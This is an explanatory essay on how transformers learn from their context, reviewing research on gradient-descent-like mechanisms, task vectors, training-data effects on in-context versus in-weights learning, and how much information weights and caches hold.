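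The first layer of the trained networks copied each token into the position after it, as in the first half of an induction head. This gave the later layers input-output pairs to learn from. A network with one linear attention layer learned to perform almost exactly one step of gradient descent on the prediction error over the sequence so far.

In deeper linear networks the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each head, but the resulting formula was hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained simple decoders to read particular quantities from the activations. The decoders read both the next item and the intermediate results of the proposed algorithm more accurately at greater depth and with more context. The same pattern appeared in standard seven-layer transformers with softmax. When the items were long enough lists of numbers, linear attention could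 replace softmax attention from the second layer on with little loss. This would not work if those layers were picking out a single best match.

These networks are clear cases of inner learners, since nobody programmed the method and it improves predictions during the run. Von Oswald and colleagues also present them as mesa-optimisers. The networks reduce a definite quantity, the prediction error on the sequence so far. It is less clear whether they represent that objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimiser, because the construction computes the direction of improvement without computing the total error.

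*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which training produces such a learner in the simplest case, one linear attention layer trained on sequences in which every coordinate rotates at its own constant rate. Training converges to a network that takes exactly one gradient step per prediction if its initial weights have a convenient form and the coordinates of the first item are independent draws from one distribution with an average of zero.

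They also proved that this learner can predict poorly. For long sequences, the single step yields the correct next value multiplied by s × x², where x is the starting size of the coordinate and s is a step size that training has fixed. The prediction is right only if s × x² equals one. When the starting values follow a normal distribution, x differs from sequence to sequence, so no single s suits them all. Training settles on a compromise value of s, and the prediction averages one fifth of the true value, however long the context. If each sequence instead starts with a single non-zero coordinate of constant size, one value of s is right every time and the network learns the task perfectly.

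Small changes in the training data also change the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues proved that training does not produce plain gradient descent when every sequence starts from a list of ones. Their simulations suggested that it produces a version that scales the step differently in each direction. Ahn and colleagues had already found a rescaled step of this kind for regression problems in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). So even in the simplest transformers, outer training tends to produce a learner adapted to the training data.

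### Choosing among tasks the model already has

Few-shot prompts for language models often look nothing like regression. If the examples are countries and their capitals and the last line is Germany, the model can't calculate the word "Berlin" from the examples and has to get it from its weights. For this reason, *gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers* argues that GPT's few-shot ability consists mostly of identifying the question and recalling the answer.

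Xie and colleagues formulated this idea mathematically in 2021. In their account, training on a huge body of text gives the model a set of latent tasks and an estimate of how common each one is. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which task is under way, and the model uses them to infer the task roughly according to Bayes's rule.

Suppose that lists of countries with their largest cities are three times as common in training as lists of countries with their capitals. Before any examples, the probability of the capital task is 25%. "France: Paris" fits both tasks equally well, so it leaves this probability unchanged. "Turkey: Ankara" fits only the capital task, since Istanbul is larger. If 1% of entries in such lists are mistakes, the probability of the capital task rises to about 97%, and the model should complete "Canada" with Ottawa instead of Toronto, even though neither example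 contains any information about Canada.

This account is compatible with gradient descent, because Bayes's rule specifies which prediction the evidence supports and gradient descent is one way to compute it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the method their networks learned can be described as Bayesian inference with the correct assumptions about the data. In their experiments, the possible tasks were the infinitely many matrices the generator could produce, so selecting a task meant estimating a matrix the network had never encountered. The example with cities had two tasks, and the model had both in advance. Whether Bayesian selection amounts to learning something new therefore depends on how large and how finely divided the set of tasks is, which the training data largely determine.

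Experiments on task vectors show more directly how language models learn from examples in their input. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model several examples of a simple task and recorded its activations at a middle layer for the last token of the prompt. They then inserted these activations, called a task vector, into a run that contained a new question and no examples. The model still performed the task, with most of the accuracy it had when given the examples. The earlier layers had evidently condensed the examples into a compact code, which the later layers could use to answer the new question without the examples.

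We would expect a compact code if the model selects a known task, since a label for the task is then enough. A compact code fits less well with the attention construction, where the query attends to the examples again in every layer and no summary of the rule forms. But a task vector could also hold a rule that the model has just worked out. In the regression example, the number 1.75 would serve as the task vector. The tasks in these experiments were mostly familiar, such as translating words or naming capitals, so we can't tell from them whether a model can form a vector for a rule it has not seen before.

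### From small networks to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected that their regression results explained only a limited part of a complex process. But in a workshop version of the later work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues went further and hypothesised that transformers perform so well in general because their design favours mesa-optimisation.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that earlier research did not clearly distinguish two claims. The first is that some set of transformer weights can imitate gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary language models, which nobody trained specifically for in-context learning, do this on any well-defined task. The constructions and the small networks support only the first claim.

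To test the claim about ordinary models, the researchers used LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights, and four text-classification datasets. They gave the model up to eight examples in its prompt. Separately, they trained it on the same examples by gradient descent, then tested it without examples in the prompt. If the two procedures were equivalent, the outputs should have agreed. Prompting gave higher accuracy in most comparisons. The model's ten most likely next words also overlapped less between prompting and training than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On news articles, training with 8 examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and reaching 69% took 512 examples.

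This is strong evidence against the proposal by Dai and colleagues that prompting a GPT model is literally equivalent to retraining it. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some layers take gradient-like steps on an internal model. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate such steps by training only one matrix in a single layer, and the results again did not match those of prompting, but they acknowledged that they could not search every part of the network where such an internal model might be.

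Shen and colleagues also used the order of the examples as evidence against gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers change when the examples are shuffled. A transformer that learned by gradient steps would also show some sensitivity to order, because each token in a language model can draw only on earlier ones, so by the second layer the first example has had less processing than the last. However, they also compared the model with order-dependent variants of gradient descent, and the model was still considerably more sensitive.

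Their remaining argument is that the construction calls for some matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. The argument is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same products.

### Can training build a loop?

A more general objection, which applies to every kind of internal optimiser, comes from *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An optimisation algorithm is a loop that proposes something, evaluates it, improves it and repeats. Genes build physical structures, such as neurons, that can act repeatedly. But in one forward pass of a transformer, each layer's weights are used at only one stage, so a loop of ten rounds needs ten copies of the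 same machinery in ten layers. According to the essay, gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others stayed fixed, and would hardly ever produce ten coordinated copies.

The essay uses this as an objection to the simplicity argument of Hubinger and colleagues. An optimisation algorithm is short in a programming language with loops, but long in a network that has to implement each round separately.

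The author then read the work of von Oswald and colleagues and conceded that it refuted the argument, but later withdrew the concession, arguing that a strange variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer network proves little. The evidence is broader than that and includes deeper networks and standard softmax transformers. Readers of the essay also suggested why training produced the loop. An attention layer is already close to a gradient step, and any layer that takes one improves the prediction, whatever the other layers do. In the table of layers above, one layer reduces the error from 6 to 3, and a second reduces it to 1.5. Training can therefore build the loop one round at a time, because each added round reduces the error.

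The objection still matters for algorithms whose early rounds are useless without the later ones, or whose steps look nothing like attention. A search through long plans might be one example. Even then, a language model that writes out its reasoning reuses the same weights for every token, which gives it a loop outside the forward pass. A commenter raised this point, and the essay's author agreed that models can generate options, rank them and choose between them in words, but regarded that as different from an optimiser hidden inside a single pass.

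### Which heads matter in real models

Some of the best direct evidence from real language models comes from a 2025 study by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt. They compared induction heads with the heads that produce task vectors in 12 models, by switching off one kind or the other and measuring few-shot accuracy. Accuracy depended mainly on the task-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had started as induction heads and changed function during training. Copying may therefore be an early stage in developing a more abstract mechanism, which would explain why in-context learning improves when induction heads appear even though a mature model relies on them less.

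The result is evidence against the view that few-shot learning is mainly copying. It does not show whether the task-vector heads produce their code by looking up a known task, by a calculation resembling gradient descent, or by some mixture of the two. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists imitating gradient descent and inferring a latent task as the two main theories of in-context learning. No one has yet analysed how a large language model responds to a truly new task in the way that von Oswald and colleagues analysed their small models.

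### A task unlike any in training

If the examples in a prompt followed a rule that no training text used, a model that relied on induction heads would answer each question by analogy with the closest example. It would handle invented symbols easily, but it would fail wherever the right answer lay outside the examples, as 6 does in the regression problem. It would also struggle when many features mattered at once, because close matches would be rarer. Von Oswald and colleagues found this problem in their sequence tasks, where matching got worse as the items grew longer but fitting a linear rule was hardly affected.

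Given a new task, a model that selected from a limited set of familiar tasks would settle on the most similar one. Its answers could be fluent and consistent but wrong, because they would answer a different question. Once it had settled on a task, further examples would help very little. If the set included ways of combining tasks, the model could handle a new combination of familiar parts, but not a task with a new part.

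If a model took gradient-like steps on the features it learned in outer training, it would keep improving with more examples of any rule those features could express simply. Given a textbook on an unfamiliar science, such a model should progress quickly wherever the new ideas are simple combinations of old ones. Elsewhere, it would have to build the missing concept in stages, for instance by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

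Language models seem to do more than select a task they already know. In 2023, Pan and colleagues separated recognising a task from learning one by changing the labels in the examples. With random labels, a model can still recognise that it is supposed to judge film reviews, for example, but it can't learn the right labels from the examples. With arbitrary symbols that consistently stand for "positive" and "negative", it has to learn the pairing from the prompt. Larger models and more examples hardly improved performance with random labels, but both improved performance with arbitrary symbols. This is a modest kind of new learning, because the models learned new labels for a distinction they already knew.

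The small sequence models offer a cleaner test because their whole training history is known. Von Oswald and colleagues took networks trained only to continue sequences and gave them regression problems, presented as alternating inputs and outputs. The networks had not been trained on this format, yet their errors fell as the examples accumulated, and they could learn a second rule after the first. But they still paired every item with the next, as they had in training, and so treated each output as if it predicted the following, unrelated input. These false pairs made the early predictions worse before they improved, and limited the accuracy of the final ones. The networks could fit a new rule during the run, but changing which items they paired took more outer training. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training a special separator token to go between the examples.

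## Whether training rewards knowing the answer or learning it

Case 5 requires both broad knowledge and the ability to learn, and Byrnes doubted that outer training could produce both. He called this doubt the training problem and explained it with a quiz in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

### The biology quiz

Suppose outer training gives a model a biology textbook and some questions about it, then adjusts the weights according to the answers. The model can answer correctly either because it already understands the contents of the book when the run starts or because it learns them from the book during the run. Byrnes thought these compete. A model that already knows how enzymes work gains nothing from the chapter on enzymes, so training creates no pressure to strengthen the machinery that would have learned from it.

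Training can easily reward knowledge alone by asking the model questions without giving it the textbook. Byrnes thought GPT-3 was trained this way. He didn't see how to reward learning alone, because any learning task is easier for a model that starts with a better understanding of the world.

Byrnes thought evolution avoided the problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so brains had to learn. Engineers could put similar pressure on a network through regularisation, here meaning any constraint that discourages it from storing a lot in its weights. But a Case 5 model needs terabytes of knowledge at the start, and the constraint would keep that knowledge out. Byrnes allowed that there might be strategies he hadn't thought of.

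His argument doesn't show how strong the competition is or what it depends on. Researchers have since measured it in small networks, where they control all the training data.

### Common items and rare ones

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the transformer to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find a match and copy its label. As in the biology quiz, both methods gave the right answer.

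Separate tests then showed which method a network had acquired. The test of in-context learning used two characters new to the network, labelled 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so guessing would score 50%. The test of in-weights knowledge used familiar characters but left the one to be labelled out of the context, so a guess had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being correct.

When training included more bursty sequences, networks got better at in-context learning and worse at recalling labels from their weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did raising it to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. More variation among the drawings of each character also strengthened in-context learning. This surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder, but it hampered memorising more than matching.

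The results so far fit Byrnes's argument, since no network kept both abilities at a high level. That changed when Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, using a Zipf distribution in which the frequency of the character ranked x is proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0 all characters are equally common, and a larger α makes the frequencies more uneven.

With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the most common character accounts for about 10% of appearances and the top ten for about 29%, while the character ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000. Networks trained on this mixture memorised the labels of the ten most common characters but never those of the rare ones, and they could still learn new characters from the context. At α = 0, networks could only learn from the context, and they lost this ability as α rose above 1. At α = 3, three characters made up 97% of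 the data.

Natural languages have an α of about 1, which matches the best setting Chan and colleagues found. They called the match a coincidence, since the best setting may depend on other details of training. More generally, they found that a single dataset can reward both abilities if some items recur often and many others rarely do. Network design also matters. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance at in-context learning, even on data that produced it in transformers.

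### How many tasks make memorising a poor strategy

A network can solve the Omniglot task by finding a match. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) asked when a transformer would learn a whole classification task from examples. They made new tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels. They used the same transformation for every image in a task. The transformer read a series of labelled images and predicted the label of each new image.

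When the transformer was trained on few tasks, it memorised them all, and further examples during a run didn't help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but this didn't help on new tasks. Examples improved its accuracy on new tasks only when it was trained on at least 8,192 tasks and the network was large enough.

The resulting method also worked on other kinds of image. After training only on digits and then seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the transformer classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time. An ordinary network updated by gradient descent after every example reached 51%.

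Limited storage helps explain the change. Kirsch and colleagues also trained networks that saw one image at a time and so could only memorise. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size. A general learning method needs no extra room for each new task, so it becomes the better use of the weights once there are enough tasks. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues also favours computation during the run when training is more varied.

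The network often took a long time to learn the general method. In one experiment the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. The delay disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same arrangement of labels in a fraction of each training batch. The network memorised that arrangement first and then learned the general method. The researchers suspect that language also contains many easily memorised parts that help training in this way.

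Another of their experiments combined prior knowledge with learning during the run. Before scrambling the inputs, they passed each image through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then tested the transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With about 100 examples, accuracy rose from 19% to about 45%. The ImageNet network had learned a lot about photographs, but because of the scrambling and shuffling, the transformer could not get the answers directly from that knowledge.

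This matters for the biology quiz because Byrnes treated a better understanding at the start as a reason to learn less. Someone who knows chemistry has an easier time with a biology textbook but still has to read it. The experiment doesn't fully answer him, because people trained the ImageNet network separately and attached it to the learner, whereas in Case 5 one training process has to produce both.

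### When training favours the worse-scoring solution

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a case where they could calculate the best possible predictions for each strategy. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The correct output was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples per sequence, and every training sequence used a task from a fixed pool.

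The predictor with the lowest possible training loss treats the pool as the complete set of tasks. If each task has one input, the pool holds only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the examples come from a new task, "multiply by 2.4", this ideal memoriser will settle on 3 and give it a higher probability as it sees more examples. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a rule to noisy data, would end up close to 2.4.

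With up to 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the ideal memoriser. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it began to do well on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues then trained it on more sequences from the same pool. The extra training made it more like the memoriser when the pool had up to 16,384 tasks, but more like ridge regression when the pool had 32,768 or more. This happened even though the pool was still finite and the standard training run had covered each of the 32,768 tasks nearly 4,000 times.

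Byrnes argues from incentives, and here the incentive favoured memorising at every pool size, because the ideal memoriser always had the lower training loss. Gradient descent still produced the general learner above the threshold, so we can't predict which solution training will find just by comparing their training losses. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a 2025 paper, proposes that both kinds of predictor are rational adaptations to the data under limits on computation.

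The threshold varied with training and network size. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls the weights towards zero, lowered it, but the networks also performed worse. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. This effect of size could be a concern for large language models, which can memorise far more, but widening the standard network did not change its threshold.

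The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner therefore doesn't need to train on most of the possible tasks before it can handle a new one.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences so that the context always contained the answer. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while in-weights knowledge slowly grew. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that in-context learning was fading.

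Deeper networks didn't prevent the decline, and neither did replacing the drawings with token embeddings from the language model LLaMA, which are the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. More characters slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution. Wider networks kept more of their in-context learning, which suggests that the two abilities had been competing for space in the activations.

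The most reliable remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. At a suitable strength it preserved in-context learning throughout the training runs, but the networks kept little or no in-weights knowledge. Byrnes had expected this kind of trade-off from regularisation. The only effective way Singh and colleagues found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

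A later experiment explains part of this result and limits how far it applies. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with two labelled drawings of characters and a third to label. The strategy that eventually dominated was a hybrid in which the network retrieved a character's memorised label, located it in the context and copied it. The network chose the right label 98.7% of the time even when that label was attached to the wrong drawing, but its accuracy was barely above chance when the label was missing from the context.

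In-context learning and the hybrid strategy used the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it. Most of the change from one to the other took place in the first layer. To test whether the shared layer mattered, the researchers changed the labels in every new sequence, which made memorising useless. A new network struggled to learn from these sequences, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. In-context learning therefore developed more easily when memorising was also possible. But a network that had already fully learned the hybrid strategy on other data did not develop in-context learning when the researchers switched it to bursty sequences.

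They called this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Some of the machinery that training builds for using stored knowledge can also help a network learn from its input. This complicates Byrnes's picture, in which knowledge only removes the reason to learn.

The researchers suspected that the hybrid strategy eventually won because matching was imperfect. Two drawings of the same character differ, whereas a memorised label is always the same. When they put an exact copy of the drawing to be labelled in the context, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. Ordinary text often meets this condition, since a name is usually spelled the same way throughout a document.

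Singh and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in language might explain why no one had reported such fading in large language models. Neither of their studies trained one. The closest evidence comes from Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. They analysed a simplified model with a gate that chooses between an in-weights predictor and an in-context predictor, and worked out conditions for each kind of learning to emerge. They then trained a full language model further on different collections of prompts and produced similar behaviour of both kinds. The competition can therefore occur beyond tiny networks, though a chosen collection of prompts is much narrower than the text on which such a model originally trained.

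### The same trade-off in people

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) reports an experiment in which 530 people and a set of transformers had to learn a rule to respond to a query in a sequence. Repeated examples led both groups to recall past answers, while diverse examples led them to apply the rule to new queries. A balanced mixture let them do both. Since people don't learn by gradient descent on a transformer, the similarity between the groups suggests that the trade-off depends at least partly on the data.

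People benefited from a schedule that emphasised diverse examples early on, but transformers did not, according to *Do humans learn like transformer networks?*, the preprint of the same study. People can also benefit from practising one type of problem at a time. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) points out that such a schedule generally makes neural networks forget earlier material, because new learning overwrites information stored in the same weights.

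The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) describes another difference in how people and transformers respond when the mixture of data changes. People kept their earlier strategies while adapting, and quickly went back to them when the original mixture returned. The review also notes that most of this research has used simple association tasks. Researchers still know little about how the distribution of data affects language learning that involves long-range dependencies or complex structure.

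### Why ordinary text can reward both

These experiments suggest an answer to the biology quiz. Knowing a fact already reduces the reward for learning it during a run, but not for learning a different fact that training could not have supplied in advance. Ordinary text contains many facts of both kinds.

A language model's loss, measured in bits, rises by one bit each time the probability it gives to the correct word halves. Suppose that, without any relevant information, the model gives the correct name a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is a loss of 10 bits. With the right information, the loss is close to zero. Suppose also that the model reads each document once during training, and ignore the few readings it needs to store a fact.

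| What the model has to predict | Documents that mention it | Mentions per document | Bits saved by storing it in the weights | Bits saved by learning it from the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| The mayor of a small town | 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| A character in one novel | 1 | 200 | 0 | 1,990 |

Training rewards a model for storing the capital of Australia in its weights because the capital comes up in a million documents, and a document that mentions it only once gives the model no earlier mention to copy. But if a character's name appears 200 times in one novel and nowhere else, the weights can't contain it before the model trains on that novel, and storing it afterwards doesn't help. The model can only reduce its loss on the name by learning it at its first appearance and using it at the other 199.

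The two abilities compete in the case of the mayor. If the model can learn the name from each document, storing it saves only another 500 bits, for the first mention in each of the 50 documents. Byrnes is right that, in this case, a model that already knows the name gains nothing from learning it again. But a model with a great deal of knowledge can still have a lot to learn, because it doesn't already know the names in the next novel.

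Storing any one name saves too few bits to be worthwhile, but the ability to learn names works in every document. If a million novels each had one such character, the same copying method would save nearly two billion bits across them. Gradient descent therefore gets a strong and frequent signal to build the method.

The same reasoning applies beyond names. A private codebase may define a function with an unusual order of arguments and call it hundreds of times. The rules of an invented card game may appear in only one pamphlet, followed by several sample hands. General knowledge of programming or card games helps a lot, but the model still has to read the definition or the rules. Byrnes asked how to reward learning without also rewarding understanding. Training doesn't need to separate the two if the data contains enough material for which prior understanding is useful but insufficient.

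The biology textbook can serve as such material. If a model is trained on a new textbook once, from beginning to end, it has to predict chapter eight before its weights contain anything specific to that book. Whatever it can learn from the first seven chapters will reduce its loss, provided they are still in its context window. If the same facts appear in thousands of other books, the model will probably know them already and learn much less from the chapters.

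It is often hard to tell whether a large language model already knew an answer or learned it during the run. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers often can't determine how much the training data overlap with the test data. It proposes studying in-context learning in transformers trained on several smaller, domain-specific datasets, where researchers have more control.

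### Learning over weeks

The sequences in these experiments were short. Chan and colleagues used eight labelled drawings before each query, Raventós and colleagues used at most 64 examples, and the main comparison by Kirsch and colleagues used 99. Training on books and codebases rewards the same kind of learning over much longer sequences, so there is no obvious reason why the reward should stop at a few pages. But the reward depends on what the text contains, and some kinds of learning appear in text much less than others.

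When a textbook introduces a difficult new concept, its technical terms may recur hundreds of times, and a model can predict many of those appearances by copying. Understanding the concept may help with only a few words, such as those in the answer to an exercise or the next step in a proof. Training therefore rewards copying much more often than understanding. A model could get most of the improvement in prediction that long documents offer without developing the ability to learn new concepts from them.

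Records of learning over weeks are rarer still in the training data. A scientist may spend a month on a wrong idea, find out why it fails and use the lesson in the next experiment. The published paper usually leaves most of this out and presents the result in an order that suits the reader. Few documents record the whole process in order and in enough detail that learning from the earlier steps would help a model predict the later ones. Such a document would also have to fit in the context window during training.

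Developers could create the missing data. Kirsch and colleagues generated thousands of tasks from one set of digits, and reinforcement learning can reward progress across repeated attempts at the same problem. However, Byrnes's point about slow searches applies here too, since developers can do only a few runs that last for weeks. That limit could be a serious obstacle if a general learner needs thousands of different tasks, as it did in these small experiments.

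Byrnes's training problem is therefore much less serious for learning within a document than for learning over weeks. Within a document, ordinary prediction already rewards both knowledge and learning, and large language models have some of each. Over weeks, competition between knowledge and learning may matter less than the shortage of training examples in which learning for that long improves performance.

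## How much a run can hold, and whether new ideas can build on new ideas

In the discussion below *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubted that a model's activations could hold everything it would need to learn during a run. He didn't have a figure, but he was sure they held much less information than the weights. We can roughly check this from the dimensions of a large transformer, and the answer depends on whether we count the storage or the information in it.

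### A large cache for a small amount of text

Take a transformer with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, and for every token each of these stores one key and one value, both lists of 128 numbers. The cache for a single token therefore contains

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers

or about 328 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number. A million tokens fill 328 gigabytes (GB). The weights, also at 2 bytes each, take up 140 GB, so the cache outgrows them after about 427,000 tokens.

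Byrnes was wrong by that measure, but it is a poor measure of knowledge. A fixed calculation produces the cache from the input, so anyone with the weights and the text could rebuild it. The cache therefore can't contain more information about a new subject than the text does. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, identifying one token takes log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, so a million tokens carry at most 17 million bits, or 2.1 megabytes (MB). Real text carries less because much of it is predictable. If the model needed an average of 4 bits per token to identify the exact wording of a textbook, a million tokens of it would carry half a megabyte.

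The rest of the cache is still useful because it stores what the network has already worked out about each token, in a form the network can use directly when it processes later tokens. Similarly, a printed table of logarithms contains no more information than the rule for calculating them, but it saves the reader the calculation.

### How much the weights hold

The figure of 140 GB also overstates how much knowledge the weights contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models on invented biographies, with details such as a person's date of birth, university and employer. They generated the details at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information each contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to specify, and an employer drawn from a list of 263 takes about 8. They then checked how accurately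 a trained model reproduced the details and calculated the minimum it must have stored.

Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell to a twentieth of its previous level. Putting a special token in front of the useful text recovered most of the loss.

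Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can beat chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Increasing the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

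*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits from a similar experiment with random data on another family of transformers, so the constant depends on the set-up. The estimates for the 70-billion-weight model are as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per weight | Capacity of 70 billion weights |
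|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 7 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 8.75 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 17.5 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 31.5 GB |

These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the main capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues had about 7 million weights, a ten-thousandth of the number here. Still, Byrnes was right about information by a wide margin. Even the lowest estimate is more than 3,000 times the 2.1 MB that a million tokens can carry, and the estimate of 2 bits per weight is about 8,000 times that 2.1 MB.

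It matters less for a textbook than it seems to. A 300-page textbook of 128,000 tokens carries at most 272 kilobytes, and its facts probably amount to far less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, some 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. At this rate, a 100,000-word textbook would contain less than 9 kilobytes of facts, which 35,000 weights could store. The estimate covers separate facts, such as who was born where, but not skill in using them. Still, it gives no reason to think that a context window is too small for one new subject.

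Gradient descent needed hundreds of exposures to a fact to store it in the weights, whereas a transformer has the exact wording of a sentence in its cache after reading it once. When learning from a textbook for an hour, storing information quickly is more useful than having a huge capacity.

The shortage of space becomes serious when learning continues for years. One reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay on continual learning estimated that a busy speaker such as a teacher uses about 10 million tokens a year. The cache for these would take up 3.3 terabytes. Each user with such a history would need a separate cache, although all users can share the same weights. A model could save space by summarising what it had read, but it would then have to predict which details it would need later.

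### When the input contradicts the weights

Byrnes also worried about keeping knowledge in both the weights and the activations. If the model discovered during a run that one of its old beliefs was false, could the activations behave as though they had overwritten the weights?

Information in the context window can't erase what is stored in a model's weights, so a correction has to override the old fact each time it matters. Suppose the weights contain the name of a town's former mayor, and a newspaper article in the context window names the new one. If someone asks who the mayor is, attention can find the article and copy the name. But if someone asks fifty pages later for a letter to the town hall about blocked drains, without mentioning the change of mayor, the model may address it to the old one.

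A new fact such as a mayor's name affects few of a model's other answers, but a new science may contradict an assumption that the model uses everywhere. A model trained only on nineteenth-century physics would treat time as the same for all observers, and it would use this assumption in almost every problem about motion. A textbook on relativity could state the correction on its first page, but the model would need to apply it in thousands of places where its weights still favoured the old answer.

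Stored knowledge sometimes overrides the input. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the network with the hybrid strategy nearly always chose a character's memorised label, even when the context attached that label to a different drawing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a similar problem in *Introducing talkie*, for which they collected old books and newspapers to train a language model. Modern AI systems transcribed scanned pages with fewer errors than older software, but they tended to insert modern facts.

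Telling a model to set its knowledge aside is a harder version of the same task. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) discusses prompts that try to do this, including one from earlier research that gives the model a date when its memory supposedly ends and tells it to assume it never learned about anything later. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, considered prompting not enough to imitate historical language, because modern usage still shapes the model's writing even if it avoids modern facts.

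The input can also override the weights. Pan and colleagues found that language models can learn from a few examples to use arbitrary symbols in place of "positive" and "negative", though the models' weights strongly favour the ordinary words. So activations can act as if they had overwritten a weight, at least for a simple rule that stays relevant throughout the prompt. We can't tell from these cases how often a correction would prevail across a whole subject, where many of the model's learned tendencies would be wrong at once.

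### Notes in place of new weights

Rohin Shah thought Byrnes was too quick to equate learning with changing weights. In the comments on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he suggested that a system could learn linear algebra by editing an external memory, without changing its weights. A recurrent network could instead use a very large working state, which could do the job that synapses do in a brain. He also questioned the demand for open-ended learning because he doubted that people, except possibly mathematicians, could meet it, especially without paper.

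Byrnes replied that the difficulty was structural. A new bicycle mechanic soon learns thousands of connected things, such as how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider, and that touching it leaves grease on the fingers. The brain stores these so that the right one comes to mind when it is needed. Byrnes pictured knowledge as many small routines, each inactive until a relevant situation triggers it. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because other routines are triggered by the exceptions, such as file paths and calls to the operating system. A notebook has no such routines, so the relevant line becomes harder to find as the notebook fills up, and Byrnes expected the same of a large working state.

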